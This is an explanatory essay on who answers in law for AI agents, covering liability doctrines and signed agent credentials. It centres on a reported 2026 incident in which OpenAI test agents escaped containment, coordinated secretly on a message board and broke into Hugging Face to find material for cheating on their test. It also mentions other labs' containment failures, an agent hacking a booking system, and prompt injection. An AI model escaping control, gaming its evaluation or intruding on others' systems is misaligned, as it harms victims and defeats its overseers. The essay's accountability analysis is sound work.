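# Who answers for an AI agent: proposals to make a named person or the deploying company legally responsible

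## How an AI agent can do harm for which nobody answers in law

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a recipe, an agent might plan a week of meals, order the ingredients and pay for them. Agents have done things on real computer systems that would be crimes if a person did them, and lawyers, legislators and technical groups have proposed ways to make a known person or company answer for such acts. The proposals include digital signatures that tie an agent to a party who accepts responsibility for it, rules that treat the agent's act as the act of the company running it, new corporate offences, and personal liability for chief executives. They all stem from a concern that under present law, particularly in the US, an agent may be able to break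 into somebody's servers without anyone having to pay damages or stand trial.

An agent usually involves more than one party. The developer trains the model or builds the agent software. The deployer runs the agent or puts it to use, including internally, and the user gives it a task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. That customer might blame the man, the company that supplied the agent, or the company that trained the underlying model. A cloud provider may also have a role, and blame is even harder to divide if anybody can download and alter the model. Srinivasan (2026) observes that most debate about AI liability assumes this chain of developer, deployer and user, as does the European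 Union's AI Act, and that this approach leaves gaps when an agent does something nobody considered when designing it.

### The legal terms

Civil liability means that an injured party can sue for money or a court order. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute and punish. A driver who knocks down a cyclist may have to pay the hospital bill in a civil case and may also go to prison in a separate criminal case. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the cyclist need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

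Most crimes also require a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. A guest who goes home in someone else's coat commits theft if he knows whose it is and keeps it, but not if he mistakes it for his own.

A party is liable for negligence only if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what was reasonable, US courts can use the Learned Hand test, named after a judge. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) discusses the test in connection with AI. A party is careless if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a hotel saves $20 by not gritting its icy steps, when there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fall that would cost a guest $50,000.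 The expected loss of $500 is more than the $20 saved, so the hotel is negligent. If the guest trips on a dry, well-lit step, the hotel owes nothing, because it took reasonable care.

Strict liability, or no-fault liability, makes a party liable for harm however careful it was. The standard example is blasting with dynamite, which Tech Policy Press uses to argue for such a rule for advanced AI. Tunnels and mines require blasting, but some debris will land where nobody expected. If it damages a neighbour's roof, the blaster pays for the repair even after taking every precaution.

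Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongful act because of the relationship between them. If a pizzeria's driver hits a parked car while delivering, the pizzeria pays, even if it chose and trained the driver with great care. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* sets out an argument by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who uses a nightclub to illustrate the limits of this liability. The club is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival.

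### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI (2026), in July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research prototype. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. The agents were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

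Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model it was or whose, and it went to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* puts the whole delay at ten days, even though the agents came from one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

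Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

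According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Anthropic disclosed within days that during testing its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed, and by late August Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a nonpublic Medicare portal of the Australian government, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

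Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being and said that US law needed amending to deal with such intrusions, according to *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report published by eNCA. Fifteen states, however, demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported an investigation under Alabama's consumer protection law.

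Two lawsuits followed in San Francisco, neither brought by the victim. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under California's computer crime law in a complaint dated 29 September. It also relied on a state rule, in force since January, against the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened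 its safeguards since July. The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

### Existing law applied to the case

An AI is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and cannot be sued or convicted. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts are probably not ready to find criminal intent in anything that is not human. Only OpenAI or someone who works there could therefore answer for the break-in.

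The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), lists its principal offences: intentionally getting into a protected computer without authorisation and taking information from it, entering one in order to defraud, and knowingly sending code in order to damage one. Each depends on what somebody knew or intended. A company has no mind, so a prosecutor normally looks for intent in its staff, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents inside Hugging Face. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, pointed out that OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

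Cohen and colleagues build a possible case on a clause of the CFAA that punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result recklessly causes damage. They suggest a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and with even a restricted link to outside networks. That case is harder to make because the access itself must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not expect a criminal case to succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway.

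*United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal over a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers, is a precedent of sorts. The court upheld Morris's conviction even though he gave the program no further direction after releasing it. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built an environment that was supposed to contain its agents.

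*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by a second law firm, Alston & Bird, divides the possibilities more finely, into three cases. In the easy case, a user tells an agent to hack a target, so the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. In the middle case, a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, and a court would ask how foreseeable the intrusion was. In the hard case, an agent does something neither developer nor operator could reasonably have anticipated, and the firm thinks the necessary intent may be difficult to prove. The firm adds that courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the facts as knowing them, a doctrine called wilful blindness, and that evidence that an operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could weaken a claim that the agent's action was unforeseeable. OpenAI switched off controls for the test, but whether it ignored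 warnings is in dispute.

The federal government has not changed the offence either. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to give priority to prosecuting AI-enabled hacking but, as Alston & Bird point out, does not widen the CFAA. The statute also lets victims sue, but only for loss from "a violation", so a civil claimant faces the same questions of knowledge and intent.

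Vicarious liability looks more promising, since it does not require the company itself to have intended harm or been negligent. Weil told readers of the newsletter *Transformer* that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct. But the rule makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another, and a model, which is neither an employee nor a person, cannot commit a wrong in law. This result is odd when compared with the nightclub example. The agents were working on the task OpenAI had set them, not pursuing a private quarrel, though they used means it had not allowed. That is close to the kind of misconduct for which employers are regularly held liable.

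That leaves negligence, which requires the claimant to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the loss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than negligence, but it alleges most of what a negligence lawyer would want to plead. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI describes the same environment as highly isolated. It wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the state alleges that, on OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days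 later. If the state is right, a court could find the monitoring careless even if the test environment was isolated well enough.

Nobody can say with confidence what reasonable care required, because the situation was new. Tokson called the standard "a bit unwritten" for that reason. Calo said OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, since it should now be fairly easy to prove that a company could have foreseen such an escape. The first victims of a new kind of accident therefore have a weaker case than later victims.

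Causation is also hard to prove, because better monitoring might not have stopped the agents in time. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where a court that cannot tell whether proper treatment would have saved the patient may award damages equal to the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's failure caused it. If the loss was $1 million and there was a 60 per cent chance that decent monitoring would have prevented it, the claimant would get $600,000. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried about proof. She told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without looking inside the software. A court might draw a similar inference when a test agent turns up on a stranger's servers.

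Strict liability would not require proof of carelessness, but Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Product liability does not help much either. Herbosch explains that most harmful AI behaviour counts as a design defect, and that the test for one is usually whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the test for negligence. Product liability law also deals with things that companies sell or distribute, whereas OpenAI never meant to release the prototype.

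Harm can also go unanswered in law when the injured party has a good claim but does not bring it. Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the repairs within days and chose not to bring a claim. The title of California's complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief" as remedies, but not damages for Hugging Face.

### Whether the gap is real

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) concludes that there is a gap and calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. If an employee breaks into a system, the company may have to pay heavily. If Weil is right about vicarious liability, neither the company nor anyone else owes anything when an AI agent does the same, provided the company took reasonable care or the victim cannot prove that it was careless. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents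 Act, Who Answers?*, also finds liability gaps, especially for model developers. The question has some political importance because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Others think ordinary law already covers much of this conduct. Herbosch, writing seven months before the incident, argued that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people suppose, and that negligence and product liability law can be applied to them "with targeted adjustments". Courts have shown some willingness to hold the companies behind AI systems responsible. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. A federal court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which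 is on hold during an appeal. The court applied existing computer-access law and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. In Germany, a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, places that ruling in the long argument over who is responsible for published words.

These cases help less than they seem to, because neither company had lost control of its system. Perplexity knew that Amazon objected, since Amazon had expressly told it to stop, and Google publishes its summaries on purpose. Herbosch concedes that existing law does not fully give developers the right incentives, and he would make them strictly liable for some failures that come from poor training data. His position is closer to Weil's than the titles of their articles suggest. Existing law seems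 adequate where a person directed the hacking or plainly should have foreseen it. It is weakest where an agent goes beyond its task in a way the company did not want and took steps to prevent, which OpenAI says happened in July.

### The three choices

Any proposal to make someone legally responsible for such harm has to settle who that is, which of the agent's acts they answer for, and whether having taken care is a defence.

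Deciding who should answer for the agents seems simple in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set the task, making it developer, deployer and user at once. Lopez (2026) notes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In the fitness-class case, these roles may belong to three different parties, and a rule that names only the developer will produce a different defendant from one that names whoever switched the agent on. A rule can also name an individual, such as the chief executive. None of these rules helps the victim until somebody can establish whose agent it was.

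A proposal may cover only a short list of serious acts, or any act that would be unlawful if an employee did it. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy takes the narrower approach and would hold companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. A proposal also has to settle whether a company answers for acts it did not authorise. If it does not, the rule would miss the July intrusion, because OpenAI had authorised hacking only inside the test.

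Experts disagree most openly over whether a company should be liable even if it took reasonable care. Some would make a company pay whenever an agent it deployed breaks out and does damage, Tokson told AFP, while others would first ask whether the company was negligent or the escape was an accident it could not have foreseen. If OpenAI's test environment and monitoring were reasonable for July 2026, Hugging Face would bear its own losses under a negligence rule, but OpenAI would pay for them under strict liability. A legislature can also accept reasonable care as a defence but require the company to prove it. That requirement would matter a good deal in a case like this one, because OpenAI holds nearly all the records of what the agents did and who was watching them.

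## Signed agents: tying an agent to a party that accepts responsibility

When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it knew that an AI system had carried it out but not whose system it was. Several proposals would have agents carry a credential, a digitally signed record of who is behind the agent and what it may do. In the fullest version, the signer also accepts legal liability for the agent. Agents seldom carry such credentials today. Most deployments rely on hand-managed access lists and unsigned credentials, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), a summary of its advice to the US standards agency. The foundation develops standards for online logins. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), edited by Tobin South, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it personally.

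### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on two related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only a holder of the private key can make one.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Suppose a caterer wants to sign an order for chairs. Its public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Software first computes a number from the order, called a hash, which serves as the document's fingerprint. Say the hash is 5. The caterer's computer raises 5 to the power of 7, divides the result by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The shop cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash it computed from the order. In symbols, the signature is s = hᵈ mod n and the check is sᵉ mod n = h, where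 h is the hash, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If somebody changes 40 chairs to 400 on the way, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

A forger needs the 7, and could work it out here by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no published method can factor in a practical amount of time.

The check shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the order. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be the caterer. To guard against this, a body that others trust can sign a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given person or company. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's website from an imitation.

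A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without looking at them. Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certification scheme for agents could fail in the same way if certifiers collected fees from applicants and faced no consequences for approving bad ones.

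### From a verified company to a logged act

Suppose the caterer wants an agent to buy 40 folding chairs for a wedding on Saturday. A certifier confirms that the company exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it, then certifies the company's public key. The company should keep the private key where the agent cannot copy it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' own keys in hardware too, because the secrets most agents now hold are easy to copy and an agent can be persuaded to bypass the controls that protect them.

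The company then signs a credential for the agent. A detailed list of what one might contain comes from Erik P, in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. An annex, written for the US standards agency in January 2026, lists these fields:

- an identifier for the agent
- a hash of its configuration, including the model and tools
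- the kinds of action it may take
- start and end dates
- a way to check whether the credential is still valid
- references to the developer, deployer and operator
- the issuer's name and signature

The configuration hash is meant to stop a company from getting approval for one model and running another. It cannot replace the identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a hash of the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the agent should not be able to transfer its credential.

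The caterer's credential lets the agent spend up to $2,000 on chairs and delivery, and expires on Friday night. Under the full scheme, the credential also needs an acceptance of liability, such as a promise to pay for loss caused by this agent or any agent it appoints.

The agent has its own pair of keys, and the credential includes its public key. When the agent orders the chairs, it sends the shop the credential and signs the order with its private key. Many services today instead accept a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the safer arrangement, in which each use requires a fresh signature over the details of that request, so a thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot use it. This protection matters if agents steal credentials, and the July intruders reached several of Hugging Face's.

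The shop's software checks that the certificate is genuine, that the caterer signed the credential, that the credential hasn't expired or been cancelled, that the agent signed the order, and that the order is within the limits. If any check fails, the software refuses the order. Erik P's rule is "no credential, no action", and he compares the process to a cash machine. A Citibank customer can take $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday because the machine checks the card and PIN immediately, and the banks settle on Monday from the record.

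The shop's software also signs a receipt for each order, including those it refuses. The receipt gives the time, the agent, the credential it relied on and a hash of the instruction. It also includes the hash of the previous receipt, so deleting or editing a receipt breaks the chain of hashes.

If something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the receipt to the agent's key, the key to the credential, and the credential to the caterer's certificate. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a similar search that traces an unauthorised network intrusion to the human principal. The shop does not have to know the caterer's name from the start. Chan and colleagues compare the arrangement to car licence plates, and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when someone needs it for legal action. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system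 in China that similarly separates the link from act to agent from the link from agent to person.

The caterer can also revoke the credential before it expires by notifying a status service that shops check. The revocation takes effect at each shop only when that shop next checks the service. If the caterer revokes the credential at noon and a shop last checked at eleven, an order at half past twelve may still go through.

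### When the agent appoints a second agent

The purchasing agent finds the chairs for $1,600 and hands the delivery to a freight broker's agent. The caterer does not deal directly with that agent, so the haulier needs a chain of records leading back to the caterer.

| Record | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate | Certifier | The caterer's legal name and public key |
| 2. Credential | Caterer | The purchasing agent's public key; chairs and delivery up to $2,000; expires Friday; acceptance of liability |
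| 3. Sub-credential | Purchasing agent | The delivery agent's public key; one delivery up to $300; expires Thursday |
| 4. Booking | Delivery agent | Date, address and price, with records 1 to 3 attached |
| 5. Receipt | Haulier | Time, hash of the booking, accepted or refused |

If the delivery agent tries to book a van for $900, the haulier's software compares the price with the third record and refuses the booking, so nobody owes anything.

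Suppose the software checks the signatures but ignores the limit, and the haulier sends the van. The caterer can show that it authorised a delivery for $300. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may still be bound by what an outsider would reasonably think its agent was allowed to do. But the haulier had been given the limit. The paper also discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 US states, under which a party that skips an agreed security check may be unable to hold the other side to an error the check would have caught. The haulier would therefore probably have to absorb the extra $600 or recover it from the broker.

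The caterer could lose that protection by accepting liability too broadly. If it has promised to pay for everything the delivery agent does, the haulier can ask for the full $900 despite its own carelessness. A sensible promise would exclude overspending that the other side could have caught but still cover harm to people who had no chance to check.

Suppose the haulier has no vans free, and the delivery agent breaks into the haulier's booking system and cancels a florist's van to make room. The florist loses a day's trade. If the caterer accepted liability only for acts within the agent's scope, the florist gets nothing under that promise, because breaking in would fall outside any scope. If the caterer accepted liability for any act by the agent or its sub-agents, the caterer would be responsible. If the broker had also signed an acceptance for its own agent, the florist could pursue both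 parties, and the caterer and broker would need a contract between them to settle who finally pays.

If no one has accepted responsibility for the agent, the florist has to rely on ordinary law. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a company can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or for supervising it carelessly. If an AI agent picked the second agent, they think a court would more likely treat the case as one of careless supervision. The florist would have to prove that the caterer should have watched its purchasing agent more closely, which is hard to do against a small firm that bought a standard product.

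Permissions passed down the chain can also be hard to cancel. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to give a second agent narrower permissions than the first. The purchasing agent can ask a central server for a restricted token, which makes cancellation easier but adds delay. Or it can add restrictions to its own token and pass that on without contacting the server. In the second case, if the caterer cancels the purchasing agent's credential, there is no immediate way to cancel the tokens already passed down. The white paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, so that a late cancellation does less damage.

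Another problem is that limits on individual agents don't cap their combined spending. If the purchasing agent appoints ten delivery agents with a $300 limit each, the caterer can end up owing $3,000 even though every agent stays within its limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by setting the money aside against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

Agents may also misunderstand each other's limits. South and colleagues give the example of a project-management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Bob replies with its own interpretation of what it may do, such as read-only access to the amount and vendor columns of one dataset, and either the user or Alice approves it. If Alice approves it, no person has seen the limits Bob will follow, though the record would still lead back to the user.

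### What existing designs include

Only two of the designs considered here would have somebody accept liability, and neither specifies exactly how. The *API Liability Framework*, a policy proposal published on its own website, would map every call to an API (the interface one program uses to send requests to another) to "a specific, liable human being". Depending on the context, that person might be a developer, an operator or an executive who approved the system's use, and would not have to approve each act beforehand. The proposal does not define a credential format or a rule for choosing among the three, so a company might name the employee it considers most expendable.

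Erik P comes closer to a working design. He argues that no standards body governs liability at the moment an agent acts, and asks for an attestation "binding a responsible party to the action itself". But the credential in his annex only refers to the responsible parties, and only the issuer signs it. Based on these fields alone, a developer could be listed in a credential it had never seen. To count as a party's acceptance of responsibility, the credential would need that party's signature and a statement of which losses it will pay for.

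The other designs identify agents or authorise them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with links to the instances that created it. They imagine a fraudster whose agent starts several sub-agents, through different deployers, to make scam calls. The phone company logs the sub-agents' IDs, and the police follow the links to the parent agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the IDs would mostly save time, since the police could ask internet providers to trace the calls anyway, and that the fraudster could choose a deployer that issues no IDs.

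*Infrastructure for AI Agents* goes further and proposes linking agents to a legal person. Chan and colleagues think this is useful even when that person is not fully responsible for what the agent does. They mention that an insurer, for example, might assume responsibility for some of an agent's acts, but do not explain how.

South and colleagues concentrate on permission. Their design links three tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token that the user signs to connect them. The delegation token sets limits and an expiry date, and can include an address where services report what the agent did. The OpenID Foundation's white paper also calls for tokens that name both the user and the agent. Standards for tokens passed between agents are further off. The OpenID Foundation's Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group lists the contents of such tokens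 as a gap, but leaves others to write the protocols.

The most detailed design is for payments. Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, covers instructions such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an "open mandate" on a screen that no language model controls. This mandate contains the conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase, and the merchant checks it against the open mandate. The merchant and payment processor return signed receipts. If the user later disputes the charge, matching hashes link the mandates and receipts.

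AP2 leaves others to resolve the dispute. An earlier version, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, describes its purpose as giving payment networks evidence to help them establish who is liable. This division of work is reasonable because cardholders, banks and merchants have already signed contracts that determine who bears the loss from a bad payment. AP2 also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it could not produce the third record in the caterer's chain.

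| Design | What it establishes | Acceptance of liability |
|---|---|---|
| *API Liability Framework* | A human for every API call | Yes, as a principle |
| Erik P | Identity, permission and responsible parties | Requested, but with no wording |
| Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* | Which instance acted | No |
| Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | A legal person linked to the agent | No, though an insurer could assume it |
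| South and colleagues | Who authorised what | No |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | Which user and agent acted, and with what permission | No |
| *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* | What purchase the user authorised | No, left to payment networks |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too soon to know whether such systems would work at scale. Payments have moved fastest. According to PPC Land, on 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, announced two working groups on agents and confirmed that Google had given it AP2. More general standards are still under discussion. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards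 for the internet.

### What a signature proves

If the certifier did its job and the caterer kept its key safe, a valid signature is strong evidence that the caterer approved this agent, with these limits, until this date. The delivery agent's signature on the booking shows that something holding its key sent that booking. Engineers call such records "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed them, but this holds only while the key is safe, because a signer can otherwise say that somebody else had it. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, argues that investigators should not rely on an ID alone, because people might lend their IDs, and an innocent user could be accused over a forged one and lack the expertise to show what went wrong.

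A valid signature does not show that the agent did what its signer wanted. Erik P imagines an assistant that tries to send a wire transfer after reading hidden instructions in a malicious document. His system blocks the transfer because payments above a set amount need human approval, but a smaller transfer would go through with every signature valid. Reyzelman (2026) argues more broadly in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who is making a request does not settle whether to allow it.

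Some credentials also contain claims that nobody has checked. *AI Identity* gives the example of agent cards, which operators publish to describe what their agents can do. An operator can sign a card even if the description is false.

The signature also doesn't show whether the signer was at fault. A careless caterer can have the same credential as a careful one. To prove negligence, the florist would still need to know how the caterer tested and supervised the agent. The credential might help, since a limit of $2 million for an agent buying chairs would look careless. The signature doesn't show that the signer can pay either, because a company with $100 in the bank can sign for any amount.

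The records also cover only signed interactions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that when an agent does harm outside them, only ordinary evidence can connect it to the harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a case. Even if OpenAI's agents had carried credentials, they would have had no reason to show them to a system they were entering without permission, so Hugging Face would still have had to work out from its own logs whose agents they were.

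### Whether an acceptance binds towards strangers

Suppose the florist learns of the caterer's signed promise and sues on it. The haulier could probably enforce such a promise, because the promise was part of its deal with the caterer and it relied on the promise when it let the agent in. But the florist has no deal with the caterer, and a contract normally gives rights only to the parties who made it.

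There are exceptions, which depend heavily on the contract's wording. US courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider, but not if the benefit is incidental. England has a similar rule in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which requires the contract to identify the outsider by name, class or description. "We are responsible for our agent" might not be enough. A promise to the haulier to compensate anyone the agent injures, with a right for those people to enforce it, would be much more likely to qualify.

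The florist might instead argue that the caterer made a promise to the whole world. In an 1892 English case, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its remedy and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and won the £100. But she had read the advertisement and done what it asked, whereas the florist did nothing in response to the caterer's promise and probably didn't know about it.

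Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, may help a little. US courts sometimes hold that a party which undertakes to protect others must take reasonable care in doing so. The florist might persuade a court that the caterer, by accepting responsibility, undertook to keep the agent under control. But the florist would then have to prove that the caterer did this carelessly, which the acceptance was supposed to make unnecessary.

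The authority that South and colleagues discuss does not help the florist much either, because it mainly concerns people who deal with the agent. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its systems. That result did not require a signed acceptance of responsibility, but the claimant was a customer who had relied on what the chatbot said.

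Hugging Face would be in a worse position than the florist, who can at least point to a contract between the caterer and the haulier. If an agent breaks into a system its deployer has no dealings with, the victim may have no contract to enforce. A certifier could fill this gap by certifying only those who promise, in a contract with the certifier, to compensate strangers. This could work without new legislation, but only for companies that chose to join, and they would want to cap their liability. There seems to be no decided case on a signed acceptance of responsibility for an AI agent, so a company's lawyers could not say with much confidence what it would be worth to a victim.

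A private acceptance of responsibility also cannot reduce what the victim may claim from others. Gabison and Xian recommend that AI providers and their users divide liability by contract, once courts and legislators have made clear what each would otherwise owe. Such a contract settles how the provider and user share the cost, but it does not stop the florist from suing a careless developer it was meant to protect. Nobody can take on criminal guilt by signing an agreement. A prosecutor would have to show that the caterer itself committed an offence, which usually means proving a guilty mind. A signed permission to do something illegal would be useful evidence.

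A statute could let anyone the agent injures enforce the acceptance of responsibility, even without a contract, and could set its limits. British motor insurance already works this way. If a crash victim wins a judgment against an insured driver, the Road Traffic Act 1988 generally requires the insurer to pay it, even though the victim has no contract with the insurer. Legislators could give agent credentials the same force without requiring every agent to carry one, but the scheme would then not cover agents whose deployers chose not to sign.

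## Requiring signatures by law: registries, checkpoints and agents without credentials

If signing is voluntary, mostly companies that are already careful with their agents will sign. A law that makes signing compulsory needs an issuer, a register, a checkpoint and a penalty. In the caterer's case, the certifier issues the credential. The chair shop can check the credential in the register, and a court can use the register to find the caterer. The shop's ordering system becomes a checkpoint if the law requires the shop to refuse any agent without a valid credential. The penalty falls on anyone who runs an unsigned agent, and perhaps on a shop that serves one.

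Without a checkpoint, the authorities have to look for unsigned agents after the harm is done, when the missing signature makes them hardest to trace. A shop that faces no penalty for taking unsigned orders can also win business from competitors that turn them away.

### Where a checkpoint could stand

| Checkpoint | What its operator can see | What it can block | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website or other online service | Requests to its own systems and any credential attached | Access to accounts, data and purchases | Agents that pass as people or break in |
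| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount | The payment | Harm that involves no payment |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, computing use and network traffic | The machine the agent runs on | Encrypted content, and agents on private hardware |
| Model provider | Instructions, the model's output and its requests to use tools | The model's next step | Models that people download and run themselves |

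In the earlier example of the delivery agent that broke into the haulier's booking system and cancelled the florist's van, only the company running the model could have watched the agent write the commands and stopped it before the next one. The haulier would have seen a login and a cancellation. A payment network would have seen nothing, because no money moved, and the cloud provider would have seen encrypted traffic between two companies that do business with each other.

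That makes the model provider the best-placed checkpoint in many cases, but a court may need to examine the provider's own conduct. In July, OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer, and California alleges that the company learned of its loss of control from the victim.

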